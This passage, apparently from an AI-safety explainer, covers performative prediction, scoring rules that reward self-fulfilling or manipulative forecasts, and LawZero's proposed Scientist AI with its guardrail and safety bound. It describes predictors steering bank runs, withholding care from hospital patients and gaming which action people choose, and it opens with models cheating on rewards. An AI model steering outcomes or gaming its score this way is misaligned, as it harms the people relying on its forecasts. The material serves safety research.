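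Researchers can also plant opportunities to cheat that an ordinary judge would overlook, and reward the model for admitting that it took them. They hope this makes admitting faults a habit that extends to cheating they didn't set up. The vault's human operator did much the same thing by labelling the theft that used flaw 9. This lets the reward cover more cases, but a model that reports what it did still earns the same score on all of them as a model that predicts what the researchers already know.

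## Training a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers

Even when everyone can see how an event turned out, a strictly proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most later work keeps it.

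Some forecasts do affect the event. If a trusted source announces that a bank run is likely, people withdraw their money. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. In the extreme case, announcing a probability of $q$ makes the event happen with probability $q$. Every forecast is then accurate, and the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q).$$

This loss is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1. A forecaster that minimizes it will predict that the event is certain or impossible, and the prediction will make itself true. Other strictly proper rules also reward extreme predictions most, because the best expected reward under such a rule is a strictly convex function of the probability and is therefore highest at 0 or 1.

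### When the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate

Most forecasts have only partial influence, and then the one with the best score is usually inaccurate as well. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it announces $q$, the run happens with probability

$$f(q) = q - 1.5\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

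Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are *fixed points*, meaning that they are still accurate after readers have reacted to them.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The predictor gets its best score by forecasting that a run is certain, even though that forecast is off by about 5 percentage points. It also makes a run more than nine times as likely as the accurate forecast of 10% would.

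Calculus shows where the error comes from. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the expected Brier score is zero there, which gives

$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $f'(q)$ is the forecast's influence, or how much the event's probability changes per small change in the forecast. The forecaster exaggerates away from one half, and exaggerates more when the forecast has more influence. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be accurate, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the actual probability. The best-scoring forecast is then 77%, although the event happens only 71% of the time.

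Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other strictly proper scoring rules don't avoid the problem. If the forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and at random, an optimal forecast that isn't at the edge of the range is almost surely inaccurate. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the forecast with the best Brier score was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

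*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case where no forecast is accurate. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so any forecast above 70% is too high and any other forecast is too low. The best Brier score comes from forecasting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. These patients then go without it, and 90% of them die.

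Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for steering events with its forecasts. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast news, for example, the events had already happened, so no forecast could change its own score. But Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and keep doing so once its forecasts have effects. Population-based training or economic competition could also favour models whose forecasts come true because people acted on them.

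### Changing the score or the question

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules weight mistakes very unevenly. With an influence of at most 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, mistakes near a probability of two thirds count about 360 times as much as mistakes near one half. A model trained this way might forecast badly where mistakes count little. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

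Another approach keeps the scoring rule but ignores the forecast's influence during each update. The forecaster announces a probability, sees how often the event happens, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. In the bank example, any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The final forecast is accurate, and no one selected it for its score, but the bank run may still happen. In the hospital example, the forecast alternates between 90% and 20% forever.

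We can also ask for a separate forecast for each action, such as the risk of death with and without extra care. The forecaster can then gain by influencing which action people choose. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and people choose the action with the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected log score of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. If it instead gives the first action a 20% chance of success, people choose the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to $-0.56$.

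Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each gets zero whichever action people choose, so neither gains when people choose a more predictable action. Hudson's theorem assumes both predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this difference improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation a model had already learned.

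### From what people wrote to what is true

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to remove the incentive from training. Its proposed system, *Scientist AI*, contains a predictor that takes a statement $y$ and context $x$ and outputs a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirements for training this predictor.

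The first step, *contextualization*, rewrites each sentence X in the training text as a record of the form "source S asserted X", with details such as the date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements are still presented as facts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, but after contextualization each copy is a true record of what somebody said. This also helps to define the model's beliefs, because no consistent set of probabilities could be conditional on contradictory claims all being facts, whereas the records of those claims can all be true together.

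The second step introduces a *latent variable* for whether X is true. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that helps explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations for each record, and "X is true" must always be among them. The predictor can then learn about X from statements without treating them as facts. Suppose a company says its drug works, which it would do 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. The claim raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to only 60%. An independent laboratory then reports success, which it would do 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, and the probability rises to 92%.

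The third step makes the *Bayesian posterior* the target of training. This is the probability that results from updating a prior $P_0$ on the whole dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero at this posterior and positive everywhere else. Once developers have fixed the prior and the data, only one probability is optimal for each question, whereas in the treatment example beliefs of 0.3 and 0.99 earned the same reward.

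### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training must not favour one predictor over another because of those effects. Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence invariance*. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and do not use anything that happens after it answers to reward it or to choose between versions. Such events can enter a later training run only as ordinary records in its dataset.

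This rule covers training, but selection can also happen outside it. If customers abandon predictors with poor records, the competition that Hudson describes could still favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

For performative forecasts, the predictor answers questions such as "What would the chance of a bank run be if the system announced 10%?" Each question has a single answer, even when several announcements would be accurate. Separate code then decides what to announce, using criteria that people can inspect. In the bank example, the code would find fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and it could choose 10% because that leads to the least harm. The system's choice still affects the world, but it is explicit and made outside the learned predictor.

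If no announcement would be accurate, the code can choose the one with the smallest error. In the hospital example, that is again 70%, so this rule alone would repeat the harmful forecast. Doctors would learn more from the two separate answers, 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

A predictor can be accurate and still steer the outcome it predicts. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of moving up that is between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. These forecasts would all be accurate, and they would keep the number near 10.

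The formal definition of consequence invariance addresses this case. It requires, roughly, that nothing change if we swap futures that were equally likely beforehand, such as moves up and moves down. A predictor with this symmetry can't favour $+10$ over $-10$, but it could still hold the number near 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The posterior provably has the symmetry, and the training process must have it too, but a partly trained predictor may not.

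### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training only approaches the posterior, so it could produce a predictor that is accurate on most questions and dangerous on a few. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance of this. Developers first specify a harmful event $H$. A *guardrail* withholds any answer that, according to the predictor, would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. A predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the guardrail, the system would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. This second increase is measured under the posterior, not the unknown truth.

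The theorem states that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors are defined by grouping predictors into bands with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

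The proof takes a few lines, and the strength of the result depends on how small the two factors are. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is this small only because the example does. If one flaw, such as underrating slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%.

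The argument for $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that no reward encourages harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning strategy with probability $10^{-200}$. Yet reinforcement learning produces excellent Go programs, because the reward for winning guides the search. The rarity of dangerous predictors therefore offers little protection if anything in training guides the search towards them.

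Training for accuracy might itself produce a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. In the discussion of the post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, which gives the predictors no incentive to influence the future. The reply is that the model that fits the past best may still be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. If so, dangerous predictors might be common among those with the low loss that training aims for. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous predictor would also have to make coordinated errors about harm, which the training loss penalizes. Neither side has measured how common such predictors are.

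The safety case also assumes that the posterior itself would be safe with the guardrail in place, but checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%.

### Objections and replies

Few records outside science and mathematics state facts directly, so the predictor might never learn to judge whether ordinary claims are true. Bengio and colleagues reply that every recorded claim trains the predictor to make this judgment, because the Explainer always adds the question of whether the claim is true. They also expect facts to explain the data better than separate accounts of why each person made their claims, but they label this an assumption and suggest testing it.

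The posterior depends on the prior. If the drug had started at 10% instead of 50%, the same two statements would have raised it to 57%, not 92%. Training would then have a different target, though an equally precise one. Consequence invariance also depends on the prior, because the prior determines which futures count as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues propose a broad prior that favours short descriptions of the world, and they accept that the posterior can be wrong if the prior or the data are poor. They leave aside the possibility that someone designs the prior or selects the data to cause harm.

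The accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, so a real predictor could still be confidently wrong about unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues propose allowing a margin for error and withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but they leave measuring that uncertainty to future work. The safety bound holds even if training hasn't finished, provided both factors are small.

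The proposal only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. No one observes the variable "X is true", so the predictor could learn to use it to mean "a careful person would believe X". Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the data less well, because it has to agree with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions from many sources. They concede that the network may hold knowledge it can't express in words.

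In the talk, Bengio argues that such a predictor might withhold what it knows, but that people could trust its confident answers. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the answer is uncertain. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the guardrail would check whether the posterior probability of harm is below some threshold, which the prior and the data determine. But this trust depends on the variables keeping their meaning. When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio named drift in that meaning and said it was impossible to rule out completely.

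Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports that outside critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast. Wiblin also questioned Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, since companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were busy competing with one another, and that the stakes justify trying the method without a guarantee that it will work. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions.

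Most demand is for agents, and LawZero is working on an agentic version that would use the predictor to identify which actions are likely to achieve a goal safely. The published bound doesn't cover this version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

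Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. The paper by Bengio and colleagues contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to get accurate answers about what would happen if the system announced a given probability. Experiments could show that the safety argument fails, for example by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training loss, but a search that found none wouldn't prove that they are rare. The design involves training a new network from random weights, but Bengio and colleagues suggest gathering evidence with less compute by fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.
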